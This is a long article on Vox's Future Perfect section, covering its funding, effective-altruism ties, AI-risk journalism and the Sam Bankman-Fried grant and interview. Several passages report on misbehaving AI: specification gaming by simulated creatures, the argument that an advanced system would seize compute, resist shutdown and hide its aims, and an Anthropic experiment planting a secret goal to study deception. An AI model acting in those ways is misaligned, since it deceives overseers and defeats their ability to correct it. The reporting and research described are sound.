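# Vox's Future Perfect and the impact of journalism on AI risk inspired by effective altruism

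## How Future Perfect was set up and paid for

Future Perfect is a section of the American news site Vox. It covers problems that its writers consider very important and under-reported, such as global poverty, factory farming, pandemics and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Vox launched the section on 15 October 2018 with a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation, and other donors have since paid for part of its work. Its approach comes from effective altruism, a movement that some of its founders belonged to and that the section also reports on. This raises the questions of whether its journalism changes anything and whether its journalists can stay independent of their funders and of the movement that inspired them.

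### The ideas it started from

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited money and time. Its followers often choose between problems by asking how important, tractable and neglected each one is. Importance is the amount of harm at stake, tractability is how much difference extra money or work would make, and neglectedness is how little attention the problem already gets. They favor neglected problems on the reasoning that the first million dollars spent on a problem usually achieves more than the hundredth. A disease that kills many children, has a cheap treatment and attracts few donors does well on all three measures.

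The same reasoning led many effective altruists to worry about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. The harm would be enormous, and in 2018 few people were working to prevent it. Sceptics mostly dispute how likely such a catastrophe is and whether anyone can usefully prepare for it.

Effective altruists also care about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given action. This is a demanding standard for journalists. If a reporter breaks a story that a rival would have published the next day, the reporter has only brought the news forward by one day, however many people read it.

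Vox's parent company, Vox Media, still describes the section in terms close to importance, neglectedness and tractability. In *Future Perfect Fellow*, a job advertisement from spring 2026, it wrote that the section wants stories that affect large numbers of people and animals, that the wider media cover too little, and that involve solutions with "actual traction".

### From an argument to a section

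The idea goes back to the Washington Post, where Dylan Matthews and Ezra Klein worked before Klein co-founded Vox in 2014. When they were covering the finer points of Senate procedure, Matthews would ask whether any of it was really important, and Klein would reply that if they covered what was really important, they would write only about malaria. The story comes from Kelsey Piper's *Future Perfect*, a talk she gave to a conference of effective altruists in October 2019, a year after joining the section as a writer.

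Matthews put the question more fully in the newsletter for the section's first anniversary, asking what they would write about if their only instruction was to cover the most important things in the world, particularly those that other outlets mostly did not cover.

Future Perfect's first funder was the Rockefeller Foundation. According to Piper, the foundation was offering money for journalism that stepped back from the news cycle, and Matthews and Klein "jumped on it". In an earlier podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), she said that Rockefeller gave the journalists little editorial direction and wanted more room for important coverage that did not depend on the day's events. Matthews and Klein, she said, wanted the section to draw heavily on effective altruism.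 On this account, the movement's influence came from the journalists and owed little to the foundation.

Matthews led the new section with Elbert Ventura, Vox's senior policy editor. The other writers were Piper and Abby Higgins. Byrd Pinkerton produced a weekly podcast, and Sammy Fries ran a twice-weekly newsletter. According to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018), the section carried on its first day an interview with Bill Gates, an analysis of ways out of extreme poverty and an article on epidemics by the official who had coordinated the Obama administration's response to Ebola. By February 2019 only Matthews and Piper were writing for the section, with Sigal Samuel about to arrive from The Atlantic.

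Matthews thought it possible but unlikely that Vox would have run some of these stories anyway. He pointed to articles on the closure of the development charity No Lean Season, on microfinance and on preventing suicides by pesticide, none of which had any link to the week's news. His view is weak evidence because he was judging his own project, but it is hard to imagine an editor with a traffic target commissioning all of these articles.

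### What Rockefeller paid for

The grant was $380,000 over 14 months, or about $27,000 a month. Piper said it paid for a few new writers, an editor and a social media manager, and let Matthews leave the politics beat to work on Future Perfect full-time. The grant works out to roughly $4,500 a month for each of the six people on the launch team, before other expenses, so Vox probably covered some of the cost itself.

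Matt Herrick, a spokesperson for the Rockefeller Foundation, told Nieman Lab that lifting large numbers of people out of poverty would take "big, bold ideas", and that newly wealthy people and organisations were stepping forward to bet on such ideas. The foundation made the grant because it thought it was in the public interest for journalists to examine what those bets achieved. This explanation had little to do with effective altruism and nothing to do with AI. The journalists took up the subject in the podcast's second season, which was about how donors shape the movements they give to, sometimes for the worse.

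Rockefeller did not renew the grant. Piper told an audience in 2019 that the foundation was not especially unhappy with the section, but that paying for it had been a stretch from what it normally funds. She said other donors, whom she could not yet name, had agreed to support the section for the next year.

### Freedom from page-view targets

Most news sites funded by advertising need a steady supply of popular articles. Vox sold advertisements on Future Perfect's pages and kept the income, but the section did not need it to survive. Piper said that many departments at Vox had page-view targets, and that her team felt much less pressure to write whatever would attract the most readers. The section also published slightly more slowly than the rest of the site, at around three or four articles a week, because each writer had many subjects to learn.

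Nathan Labenz, who moderated the session, asked Piper whether the section's traffic could have supported it without grants. She replied that Vox had plans to keep the writers in that case. They would probably have published fewer of the stories that drew small audiences, and more about AI and plant-based meat, which did well.

This answer matters for judging what the donors bought. Articles on global health and development seldom reached beyond the section's most loyal readers, and those were the articles that the grants protected. AI coverage could already pay for itself. So once Vox had hired the team, donations probably made less difference to the amount of AI coverage than to the amount of poverty coverage. But Rockefeller's money also brought in new writers, and one of the first was Piper, who wrote much of the early work on AI. Her answer was also about a situation that never arose,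 and she gave it to an audience that wished the project well.

### Later donors

The fullest public list of donors is in a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. It was compiled from a page that Vox published in October 2021. The table also includes two grants that are not on that list.

| Period | Donor | Amount or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | Rockefeller Foundation | $380,000 over 14 months |
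| 2020 | James McClave | Not listed |
| 2020–2021 | Animal Charity Evaluators | Not listed |
| 2021–2023 | BEMC Foundation | Not listed |
| August 2022 | Building a Stronger Future, the family foundation of Sam and Gabe Bankman-Fried | $200,000 |
| 2026 | A donor whom Vox Media has not named | Three one-year fellowships |

The Vox page dates from 2021, so the BEMC Foundation's closing date must have been a plan at the time. McClave, a businessman, also joined Anthropic's $124 million funding round, reported in AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*.

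Piper said in 2019 that the section would accept money from people who liked its connection to effective altruism and from people who did not care about it, and that it would welcome donations from those at the conference. She said it would probably refuse direct funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which organises much of the movement, or from Open Philanthropy, the largest grantmaker associated with it. Such funding might make readers, and eventually the writers themselves, doubt that the writers were free to say what they thought.

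It is unclear how that rule applies to Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities based on the strength of the evidence for them. Piper told Wiblin and Harris in early 2019 that she had consulted its staff as experts for an article on which kinds of animal campaigning work. About a year later, the organisation was a donor. There is no sign that the money affected the article, which came first. Still, a reporter on this beat will keep dealing with the same few organisations as sources, subjects and possible funders, and a ban on two of the biggest does not remove that difficulty.

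### "Inspired by", but separate

The section's staff have described it as close to effective altruism but not part of it. Piper said in February 2019 that Future Perfect was "not an effective altruist outlet", although she had taken the job because she thought it was one of the best ways she could improve the world. In her talk that October, she compared its reporters to sports journalists, who do not work for the teams but assume that their readers care about sport. Future Perfect's reporters similarly assume that their readers care about the most important questions in the world.

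The section's name also kept some distance between Vox and effective altruism. Neither side wanted something like "Effective Altruism Vox". Piper said effective altruists did not want readers to blame the movement for a journalist's mistakes, and Vox did not want to commit itself to publishing whatever would do the most good. As an example of the independence required, she said the section would refer readers to GiveWell, which recommends charities, only as long as it thought GiveWell's advice was the best available, and would report in detail if GiveWell turned out to be buying yachts with donors' money.

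Vox and effective altruism were more closely linked through their people than through their institutions. "I'm an effective altruist, Dylan's an effective altruist, Ezra's an effective altruist," Piper said in the same talk. She found many of her stories by reading the EA Forum, invited effective altruists to email her ideas, and said she wanted to hear from them if an article about AI seemed likely to do harm. Matthews still called himself an effective altruist in November 2022, when the hosts of the podcast *Is Effective Altruism Right?* talked to him about how he had come to identify as one.

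Piper's list includes two of the three writers at the time and the co-founder of Vox. It leaves out Samuel and predates the larger team that followed. The 2019 talk is evidence that an effective altruist founded the section, but not that its newsroom was full of effective altruists.

Vox Media has since softened the wording. The 2026 fellowship advertisement describes the section as "inspired in part by" effective altruism. *Editorial Director*, an undated Vox Media advertisement for the manager who oversees Future Perfect, was online by July 2026. It still mentions doing good and neglected stories, but not effective altruism. The subjects it lists include philanthropy and "altruism", with AI first.

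### Growth and a change of owner

Future Perfect grew most in late 2021. Past versions of the EA Forum's *Future Perfect* entry show four people in September 2021, eight in December and nine by August 2022. One of the newcomers was Bryan Walsh, who became the section's editor. Three others may have been fellows, since Vox had advertised three one-year fellowships in July 2021, so perhaps a third of the enlarged team was on temporary contracts. Vox later promoted Walsh to editorial director, overseeing the technology, climate and world teams as well as Future Perfect (Vox, 2023).

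Vox Media, the company that publishes Future Perfect, then broke up. In May 2026 James Murdoch, the younger son of Rupert Murdoch, agreed to buy roughly half of it through his firm Lupa Systems, for more than $300 million according to people familiar with the deal. The purchase included Vox, New York magazine and a podcast network. In an interview carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *James Murdoch, intent on ‘thoughtful journalism,’ buys half of Vox Media*, Murdoch said he did not want a "daily news business" and preferred longer, more thoughtful work that did not rely on automated advertising. That is at least compatible with what Future Perfect does. The deal left out The Verge, Eater and several other sites, which the publisher Penske bought in June, according to *Penske Acquires Remaining Vox Media Brands One Month After Murdoch* (Knapp, 2026). Lupa Systems completed its purchase on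 8 July, and its new subsidiary took over the Vox Media name (Lupa Systems, 2026).

Six weeks later Vox laid off four employees. Its editor-in-chief, Swati Sharma, told the staff that the site would concentrate on changes in society, shifting power, everyday economics, wellbeing and the natural world. *Vox.com Lays Off 4 Employees After Murdoch Acquisition* (Katz, 2026) cites a source who said the cuts had nothing to do with the new owner. The list doesn't mention AI, global poverty or catastrophic risk, though an editor could fit much AI coverage under "shifting power". As recently as that spring, Vox Media was telling fellowship applicants that it planned to do more on AI and global health policy.

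Walsh left in the same month for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy (Roush, 2026, *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving*). It is unclear who runs the section in late 2026 or how many people write for it. Vox Media planned for three fellows to start in July at a salary of $74,340 each, or about $223,000 for the year before benefits. The "generous grant" behind those posts is the only recent donation with a known purpose, and the advertisement did not name the donor. Vox now also asks its readers for money through memberships, but it is not publicly known how much of that income reaches Future Perfect or whether other donors still contribute.

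## What it published on AI, and what effect can be traced

Piper was writing about AI for Vox within three weeks of Future Perfect's launch. In *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence* (2 November 2018), she argued that the risk was not just one billionaire's strange worry. She set out the full argument on 21 December in *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*.

### The 2018 explainer

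Piper usually wrote an article in a day or two, but she told Wiblin and Harris that she had several weeks to write this one and several more to revise it. Her editor began by listing about ten questions that an intelligent person might ask after hearing that some people worry about AI. The published article answers nine, including how AI could wipe people out and why nobody could simply switch it off.

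She argues that training gives an AI system a goal that may differ from the one its designers intended. In one of her examples, researchers wanted simulated creatures to jump and measured how far their feet rose off the ground. The creatures instead grew into tall poles and did flips. In her view, such failures do little damage while the systems are weak, but a far more capable system would have reasons to acquire computing power and to stop people from turning it off, because both would help it achieve almost any goal. It might also hide its intentions from anyone who could shut it down.

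Piper connected this to problems readers already knew about, such as the biases that software for predicting who will reoffend inherits from the courts. She wanted to persuade people who doubted "hard takeoff", the idea that AI will suddenly improve itself far beyond human abilities. Her argument only required them to accept that current techniques have visible faults, and that the same faults would matter more in a more powerful system.

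She gave some space to sceptics. She cited an op-ed by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who denied that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat, and quoted Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. But she used LeCun mainly to show common ground, since he supported precautions even though he thought an AI uprising very unlikely. She also wrote that most AI experts thought AI much more likely than climate change to cause human extinction. She based this on the opinion of people who study existential risks, a smaller group who mostly chose the subject because they take it seriously. She disclosed that she had donated in 2017 and 2018 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the organisations she described.

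Parts of the article are now badly out of date. Piper wrote that nobody knew how to build a system that could read a book and retain an understanding of its concepts, which chatbots now do routinely. She also cited an estimate that about 50 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety. Nothing since 2018 has settled her central argument, though researchers have begun to test parts of it on real models.

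### Language models, a slowdown and Anthropic

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research group, announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in fluent English, as office software now commonly does. Piper covered it in *An AI helped us write this article*. By 15 February people were sharing one of her pieces on the website MetaFilter, in the discussion *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019). The next day Fortune carried Kahn's *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI* (2019), about the danger that such models would produce political disinformation. Other journalists covered GPT-2 just as quickly as Piper did, so readers would have heard about it without Future Perfect.

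Four years later Samuel argued in *The case for slowing down AI* that companies should develop AI more slowly. HOLO's *Safety First! Sigal Samuel Argues for Slowing Down the AI Arms Race* (2023) quotes her comparison of investment in AI safety to quarantine in a pandemic. Quarantine spreads infections over a longer period so that hospitals can cope, and investment in safety would spread out AI progress so that society could adapt. She also answered the objections that technological progress is inevitable and that researchers need powerful AI to learn how to make it safe.

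AI companies have not slowed down since, but the idea has gained at least one powerful supporter. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for laboratories and countries to cooperate to "pace" the most advanced AI, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). It is hard to credit Samuel with this, because in the month her article appeared, more than 1,000 technology leaders, researchers and others signed an open letter asking for a moratorium.

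In July 2023 Vox published Matthews's profile of Anthropic, *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. It opens with Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, building a version of the company's Claude model with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. He and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, both thought it might, but Hubinger pointed out that if it did, they wouldn't know whether they had simply failed to make the model deceptive enough. Piper had described an AI that hides its aims as a possibility in 2018, less than five years before the experiment.

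Most of the profile is about whether Anthropic makes AI safer or only speeds it up. The founders said that they could study the dangers of advanced models only by building them, which required billions of dollars. Matthews replied that a second strong competitor, even one that stays behind, probably makes the market leader hurry. He quoted two critics of the company's strategy, who both believed the danger was real and feared that Anthropic was adding to it. He ended by saying that, given how slowly Congress moves, he would probably have made the same choice as the founders, but he asked whether the public should pay for such work instead.

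Matthews had closer links to Anthropic than most reporters. He recognised several of its staff from effective altruist conferences, and James McClave, whose foundation was funding part of Future Perfect, had invested in the company. Matthews disclosed both links to readers. The profile is also more critical of Anthropic than one would expect if McClave's money had influenced it.

The question Matthews asked is still being debated. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Franzen reported that Hubinger, who by then led alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

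### After AI risk became ordinary news

By 2023 Future Perfect no longer had a head start on other outlets in covering AI risk. Six days before Vox published Matthews's profile of Anthropic, the New York Times published its own, Roose's *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (2023), for which Roose spent several weeks at the company. By Future Perfect's own test of neglectedness, another article on the basic case for worrying about AI was now worth much less than in 2018.

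AI coverage had also spread through the rest of Vox. Walsh (2024), Future Perfect's editor, recommended AI coverage from across the site to readers that spring. Vox filed Joshua Keating's later article on the sale of AI chips to China under politics. In March 2026, Vox published *The AI industry's civil war*, on the conflicting beliefs of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Samuel now writes about AI for readers who know the basic argument, and she gives sceptics much more room than Piper did in 2018. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* (September 2025), she discussed a new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky put the probability of that outcome at 99.5%, and Soares above 95%. Samuel compared their view with the idea that AI is a "normal technology", to which society will adapt as it did to electricity. She found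 each account persuasive while reading it, but very hard to hold in mind alongside the other. She concluded that the two camps differ in their basic assumptions and values as well as in their evidence. According to a Vox newsletter, *The philosophy to shrimp pipeline*, she suggested that the best view may be something else entirely.

The disagreement she described has not narrowed. In Time, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, October 2026). A month earlier, Franzen worried more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

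In 2026 Samuel interviewed Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, for *Claude has an 80-page "soul document"*. The document describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Samuel asked whether training Claude on it really changes Claude's values, or only "the type of soul Claude pretends to have". Askell said she wanted more and better science on the question. The article is much more specialized than the 2018 explainer, in which Piper had to begin by defining AI.

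### How many people read it

The best public figures on readership come from the talk Piper gave in October 2019. About 10,000 people read almost everything the section published, while one of her articles, on the backlash against plant-based meat, reached 2.5 million people in a few days. She said only that AI "does pretty well" and gave no number, so it is unclear whether any article on AI reached an audience that large. Page views are also weak evidence of persuasion. Piper told Wiblin and Harris that very few complicated ideas stick after someone reads one 2,000-word article, and that at most she could expect some readers to look further.

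### The one measured effect

GiveWell asks people who donate through its website what led them to give. Piper reported that donors who cited Vox gave about $250,000 in 2018. By the simplest calculation, GiveWell's charities received about 66 cents for every dollar of the Rockefeller Foundation's $380,000 grant.

The calculation is unfair to Future Perfect in two ways. First, many donors leave the question blank or give directly to a charity that GiveWell recommends, so the true total was probably higher. Second, the grant covered 14 months, but the section had existed for only two and a half of them by the end of 2018. If Vox spent the money evenly from the launch, it had used about $68,000 by then, which raises the ratio to 3.7.

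But the figure also overstates the section's effect. It covers all of 2018, including the nine and a half months before the launch. Matthews had already written about effective altruism for Vox, so some donors may have been responding to older articles. Piper noted that people make most of their donations in November and December, which supports the section's claim, but she accepted that the section could not take all the credit. Some donors would have given to the same charities anyway. If Future Perfect caused only a quarter of the reported donations, the ratio falls from 3.7 to about 0.9.

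The result therefore depends mostly on guesses about what donors would otherwise have done. It is also no evidence of the AI coverage's effect, because GiveWell's top charities work on global health and poverty. Someone who reads about malaria can immediately pay for bed nets and name the article on a form, but there is no equally obvious next step for someone who reads about AI risk.

### How an explainer might reduce the risk

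Piper mainly hoped her articles would make AI risk familiar. She asked Wiblin and Harris to imagine a young person who decides to work on it. Friends and relatives might see this as joining a "weird Silicon Valley, apocalypse cult thing", or they might have read about the problem and be glad someone was working on it. She thought this difference mattered to many people but was very hard to quantify, and she doubted that teaching the public the finer points would achieve much more.

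The evidence for this effect is thin. Some readers told Piper that the 2018 explainer gave them a clear account to show to other people, but readers who disliked it had less reason to write to her. No survey appears to have compared Vox's readers with similar people who had not seen its AI coverage. The public has become more aware of AI risk, but other events may explain that. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, the technology writer Brian Merchant described getting questions about extinction in September 2026 from people who rarely talked about AI, and he attributed them to Coxon's resignation.

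Piper also hoped to bring people into effective altruism. In 2019 she imagined asking a conference audience five years later whether any of them had come because of Future Perfect. Effective altruists used the articles as teaching material. The EA Handbook (2020) included Piper's explainer in its readings on AI, and an online group assigned Samuel's article on slowing down AI as preparation for *EA Anywhere Discussion*. Most of those readers had presumably found the movement already. Matthews's profile of Anthropic describes one career change, by an engineer who had worked in disaster relief, but he switched after consulting 80,000 Hours.

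The best-documented convert is Matthews, who had been sceptical about AI risk and said publicly that he had changed his mind. Piper thought her article was part of the reason, although she suspected that he had never disagreed with her as much as he seemed to. He is only one case and, as Piper's colleague, hardly a typical reader, but he went on to write the section's profile of Anthropic.

Piper said that Barack Obama had recommended some of Future Perfect's articles and that senators often shared those about their own policies, but she did not say that any of these were about AI. There is better evidence for "AI 2027", a long forecast with data and appendices, which Vice President J. D. Vance said he had read, according to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who ran its policy team, told Matthews that policymakers deal badly with hypothetical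 risks and need to see real ones. If he is right, an explainer about future systems is unlikely to persuade them on its own.

Researchers sometimes influenced Vox, too. When Piper's explainer came out, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley posted a notice titled "CHAI Influences Vox Article" because she had quoted two of its people (CHAI, 2018).

### How publicity could backfire

Effective altruists had warned Piper that coverage of AI might do harm, and she took the warning seriously. In her 2019 talk she contrasted two stories about the risk. In the simple one, technology companies will probably do something stupid, and governments should regulate them before they do. In the more complicated one, whoever builds advanced AI, whether a company, a government or a non-profit, will face technical problems so hard that even rules that look very cautious may not prevent a disaster. If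 journalists persuaded the public of the simple story when the complicated one was true, they would use up public support and obstruct people without solving the problem.

She replied by inviting complaints from effective altruists and saying only that she hoped the section did more good than harm. Complaints might catch a technical mistake, but they would not show what ordinary readers had taken from an article. The explainer is a better defence, because she wrote in it that nobody yet knew which precautions would work.

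Wiblin also raised the danger that alarm about AI's power might make companies and governments race to build it. Piper said she tried to make AI sound as "un-sexy" as possible. She avoided promises of endless life or conquered galaxies, and stressed that a system nobody can control will not benefit even its creators. Wiblin added that Vox was only a tiny part of this debate. If so, its coverage was unlikely to do much harm or much good.

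They also discussed political polarisation. Vox has a reputation for being left of centre, so its interest in these causes might lead conservatives to see them as liberal. Piper was unsure how much this mattered. She thought almost everybody wants to prevent the destruction of civilisation, and that newspapers of every political leaning should cover such risks. But she did not want effective altruists to stop talking about politics to look neutral.

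Amodei believes something like this backlash happened. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that some of the least sensible voices came to dominate the debate in 2023 and 2024, and that by 2025 politicians were thinking more about AI's opportunities than its risks. He mostly blames sensational social media accounts, though he runs a company that sells AI and so has an interest in who counts as sensible. Yudkowsky accepts that blunt warnings may put some people off, but he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that someone still has to say what is happening. Extinction was back in the headlines a year later, so any backlash was short-lived.

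Other critics think talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points to data centres and military uses. Piper partly answers this in the explainer by tracing biased software and a future catastrophe to the same fault, but readers and editors still have limited time. Merchant also rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, yet he thinks fear of it may strengthen the movement against big technology companies.

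## The Bankman-Fried grant and the dispute over editorial independence

In August 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried was one of the two biggest funders of effective altruism. He had made his fortune from cryptocurrency, through the exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, and had promised to give almost all of it away. That month Building a Stronger Future, the foundation he ran with his brother Gabe, awarded Future Perfect $200,000 for a reporting project in 2023.

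Two news reports describe the project differently, and neither mentions AI. A Washington Post report, carried by the Anchorage Daily News as *Media companies start returning money linked to former CEO*, says the project was about climate change, global poverty and other problems. Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant* mentions "technological and innovation bottlenecks" that hold back progress.

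Matthews disclosed the grant the same month in a long Vox article on how effective altruism was coping with its sudden wealth. He named the foundation and its owner but did not give the amount.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and Vox put the project on hold with $14,000 spent and $186,000 left. On 19 December, a week after police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried, a spokesperson said that Future Perfect intended to hand over the balance "if and when a restitution fund is created". The statement appears in an update to Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed*.

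Vox does not appear to have said publicly whether it returned the money. The day after Vox's statement, the investigative newsroom ProPublica (2022) announced that it would return the $1.6 million it had received from the same foundation, out of a planned $5 million. According to Axios' *Scoop*, ProPublica moved the money to a separate account until a judge or other authority decided where it should go, and notified FTX's bankruptcy lawyers. In November 2023 it agreed to repay the FTX estate, the group of bankrupt companies that was collecting money for customers. Pollard and Randles (2023) reported in *Stanford University will return ‘entirety’ of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million* that Stanford was already negotiating with the estate's lawyers that September.

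So by autumn 2023 Vox had someone to repay, whether or not anyone had created a fund. Vox may have repaid the $186,000 without announcing it, since the sum was tiny beside the billions that FTX owed. But Future Perfect regularly asks charities to show where their money went, and Vox could have settled the matter with a one-sentence statement.

### Matthews's second thoughts

Matthews discussed the grant in *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, published in Vox in December 2022. In hindsight, he wished Future Perfect had not taken the money, which had not helped its reporting and had put its reputation at risk. But he did not regret the decision, given what the staff knew at the time. He argued that journalism badly needs money, since employment in American newsrooms fell by 26% between 2008 and 2020, and that there had been little reason to think Bankman-Fried's fortune was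 dishonest.

The point about dishonesty is fairly convincing. Richard Tofel, a veteran media executive, told the Washington Post that nobody had seemed to doubt that Bankman-Fried was enormously rich. Chris Roush, a dean of communications at Quinnipiac University, replied that newsrooms should have looked harder, because cryptocurrency was volatile and its finances were opaque. A closer look might have made Vox wonder whether the money would last, but it probably would not have uncovered a fraud that FTX's own investors had missed.

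The point about journalism's finances is weaker, because it explains why Vox wanted a donor but not why it should have accepted Bankman-Fried. Piper had said in 2019 that Future Perfect would probably refuse money from Open Philanthropy to protect its independence. In August 2022 Matthews put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $12.8 billion and that of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who fund Open Philanthropy, at $13.8 billion. The same objection applied about equally to Bankman-Fried, and anyone at Vox could have seen that without knowing about the fraud. Matthews's essay doesn't address this objection.

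Matthews also said that people from Bankman-Fried's charitable or political networks had pitched ideas to him a couple of times and copied Bankman-Fried into the emails. This makes the problem look worse, and Matthews remarked that most foundations do not work like this.

Most of the essay is about what had gone wrong in effective altruism. Matthews blamed an immature culture that gave philosophers too much influence, put no distance between a donor and his giving, and set no firm limits on what people might do to achieve a good outcome. He did not blame billionaires' donations or the idea of taking a well-paid job to give the money away.

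Matthews's best example was Bankman-Fried's statement to the economist Tyler Cowen that he would keep playing a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, so someone who cares only about that number would never stop. After ten rounds the expected number is about 1.2, but the player has a 1-in-840 chance of having 1,024 Earths and will almost certainly have none. Matthews thought Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had made a similar double-or-nothing bet with their customers' money, although the account he relied on was unconfirmed at the time.

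The philosopher Richard Chappell agreed with half of this. In *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"* (Chappell, 2022), he wrote that effective altruists needed more respect for established procedures and more advice from people who had run institutions. But he saw no reason to blame philosophy, since no philosophical view made Bankman-Fried's decisions wise. He added that Matthews thought the movement's funders had mostly chosen sensible projects. Chappell argued that, if so, Matthews was really complaining about how effective altruists presented their ideas.

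Another reader replied that FTX was not an effective altruist organisation, and that the movement had no say in how Bankman-Fried ran it. The reader also doubted that a more independent foundation would have prevented much of the damage, because its grants would still have come from a fraud and stopped without warning. This seems right, since even ProPublica, a large and well-established newsroom, had to give the money back.

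### The messages to Piper

After resigning from FTX on 11 November, Bankman-Fried talked to almost any journalist who asked. Within days Piper sent him questions in private messages on Twitter, and to her surprise he answered. The next day Vox published her article, *Sam Bankman-Fried tries to explain himself*, which was mostly screenshots of the conversation.

Piper asked whether "the ethics stuff" had been "mostly a front". Bankman-Fried said yes, then added that this wasn't all of it, "but it's a lot". He said his public support for good regulation had been "just PR", swore about regulators, and said they did nothing to protect customers. When she asked about his assurance that FTX never invested customers' deposits, he called it "factually accurate", on the technical ground that Alameda, not FTX, had used the money.

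Effective altruists disagreed about what Bankman-Fried meant by his remark on ethics. Some thought he had admitted that he never cared about the movement's aims. Others thought he meant only the moral rules he had claimed to follow while pursuing those aims, such as not harming people for the greater good. The second reading fits the conversation better, because Piper had been asking him about those rules.

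Shortly after the article appeared, Bankman-Fried wrote to Piper that he had not meant all of the messages to be on the record and asked whether she could take the article down, but she did not. He then told his Twitter followers that he had been talking to "a friend of mine". Vox disputed this. White reports in *The FTX trial, day eleven* that a spokesperson said the two had spoken directly only a few times several years earlier, apart from one interview in 2022.

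Piper defended herself at length on the EA Forum. At the start of the 2022 interview, she had explained to Bankman-Fried what "on the record" means, and he had been politely impatient because he already knew. In the days before their Twitter exchange, he had given on-the-record interviews to the New York Times and the Washington Post. Before publishing, she had emailed him from her Vox account to tell him she was writing about what he had said and to check that nobody had hacked his Twitter account. He confirmed that the messages were his and did not object to the article.

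Piper's critics on the forum replied that she had never asked Bankman-Fried's permission, and that he would obviously have refused. Some thought her casual tone and emoji reactions made the exchange feel like a chat between friends. She also emailed him only after he had said everything, and asked only about the account. Piper first wrote that she thought he was comfortable with publication. She later changed the sentence, accepting that he obviously had not wanted the harshest parts in print.

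Other commenters pointed out that anything a person tells a reporter is on the record unless both agree otherwise beforehand. Piper said she normally goes beyond this rule by reminding inexperienced people that she may quote them. She had taken less care with Bankman-Fried because he was experienced and about $10 billion was missing.

Her evidence that he knew he was talking to a working reporter is strong. Her critics have a better case that she let him misjudge what kind of article she would write, but that is a much smaller fault, and the public had good reason to want his answers.

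The messages reached a jury in October 2023. Bankman-Fried's lawyers tried to exclude them, partly because, they said, he had been making offhand remarks to someone he considered a friend. The prosecutor, Danielle Sassoon, used the same claim against him, arguing that he was more likely to be telling the truth if he thought he was speaking privately to someone he trusted. The judge overruled all the objections. The ruling doesn't settle whether Piper treated Bankman-Fried fairly, since the prosecution's argument was strongest if he did think he was talking privately to a friend.

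The jury convicted him, but it is hard to say how much the messages mattered. Jurors also heard from former colleagues who had pleaded guilty and from an accounting professor who had traced customers' money through the companies' bank accounts.

It is also unclear whether Piper needed her links to effective altruism to get the interview. She thought Bankman-Fried might have expected a fellow effective altruist not to hurt him. But he also talked to White, a well-known critic of cryptocurrency, hours before his arrest. If Piper had not written to him, another reporter might have gotten similar admissions from him that month.

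Her decision to publish the answers is better evidence of independence. "It is not my job to protect EA," she wrote on the forum, and the article embarrassed the movement during the worst scandal in its history. Publishing them is weaker evidence that Future Perfect would have risked losing a donor. By then Bankman-Fried had nothing left to give, and Future Perfect, which had taken his money, would have looked terrible if it had kept his messages private.

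### What his money might have bought

Critics of the grant made several complaints that are easy to confuse: that a donor might control what an article says, that a donor might influence which subjects a newsroom covers, and that journalists might favour a donor simply because they already share the donor's worldview.

*Did Sam Bankman-Fried's Millions Buy the Media's Loyalty?* (Soave, 2022), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, raised the possibility that Bankman-Fried had bought favorable coverage and complained that newspapers were treating him gently even after FTX's collapse. But Soave's main examples were the New York Times and the Washington Post, and neither had taken Bankman-Fried's money. Defector was far more hostile to the grants than Soave, yet dismissed the idea that Bankman-Fried had bought anyone's loyalty.

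According to Matthews, the grant's terms let Future Perfect keep ownership of its work and full editorial independence. His writing from August 2022, when the grant was new and Bankman-Fried was still rich, is better evidence than his word. That month Matthews called cryptocurrency "mathematically complex garbage" and said it was morally questionable to advertise it to ordinary people. He also repeated some of the flattering details found in many profiles of Bankman-Fried, such as his modest car and beanbag bed. There is no sign that the foundation asked for any of this.

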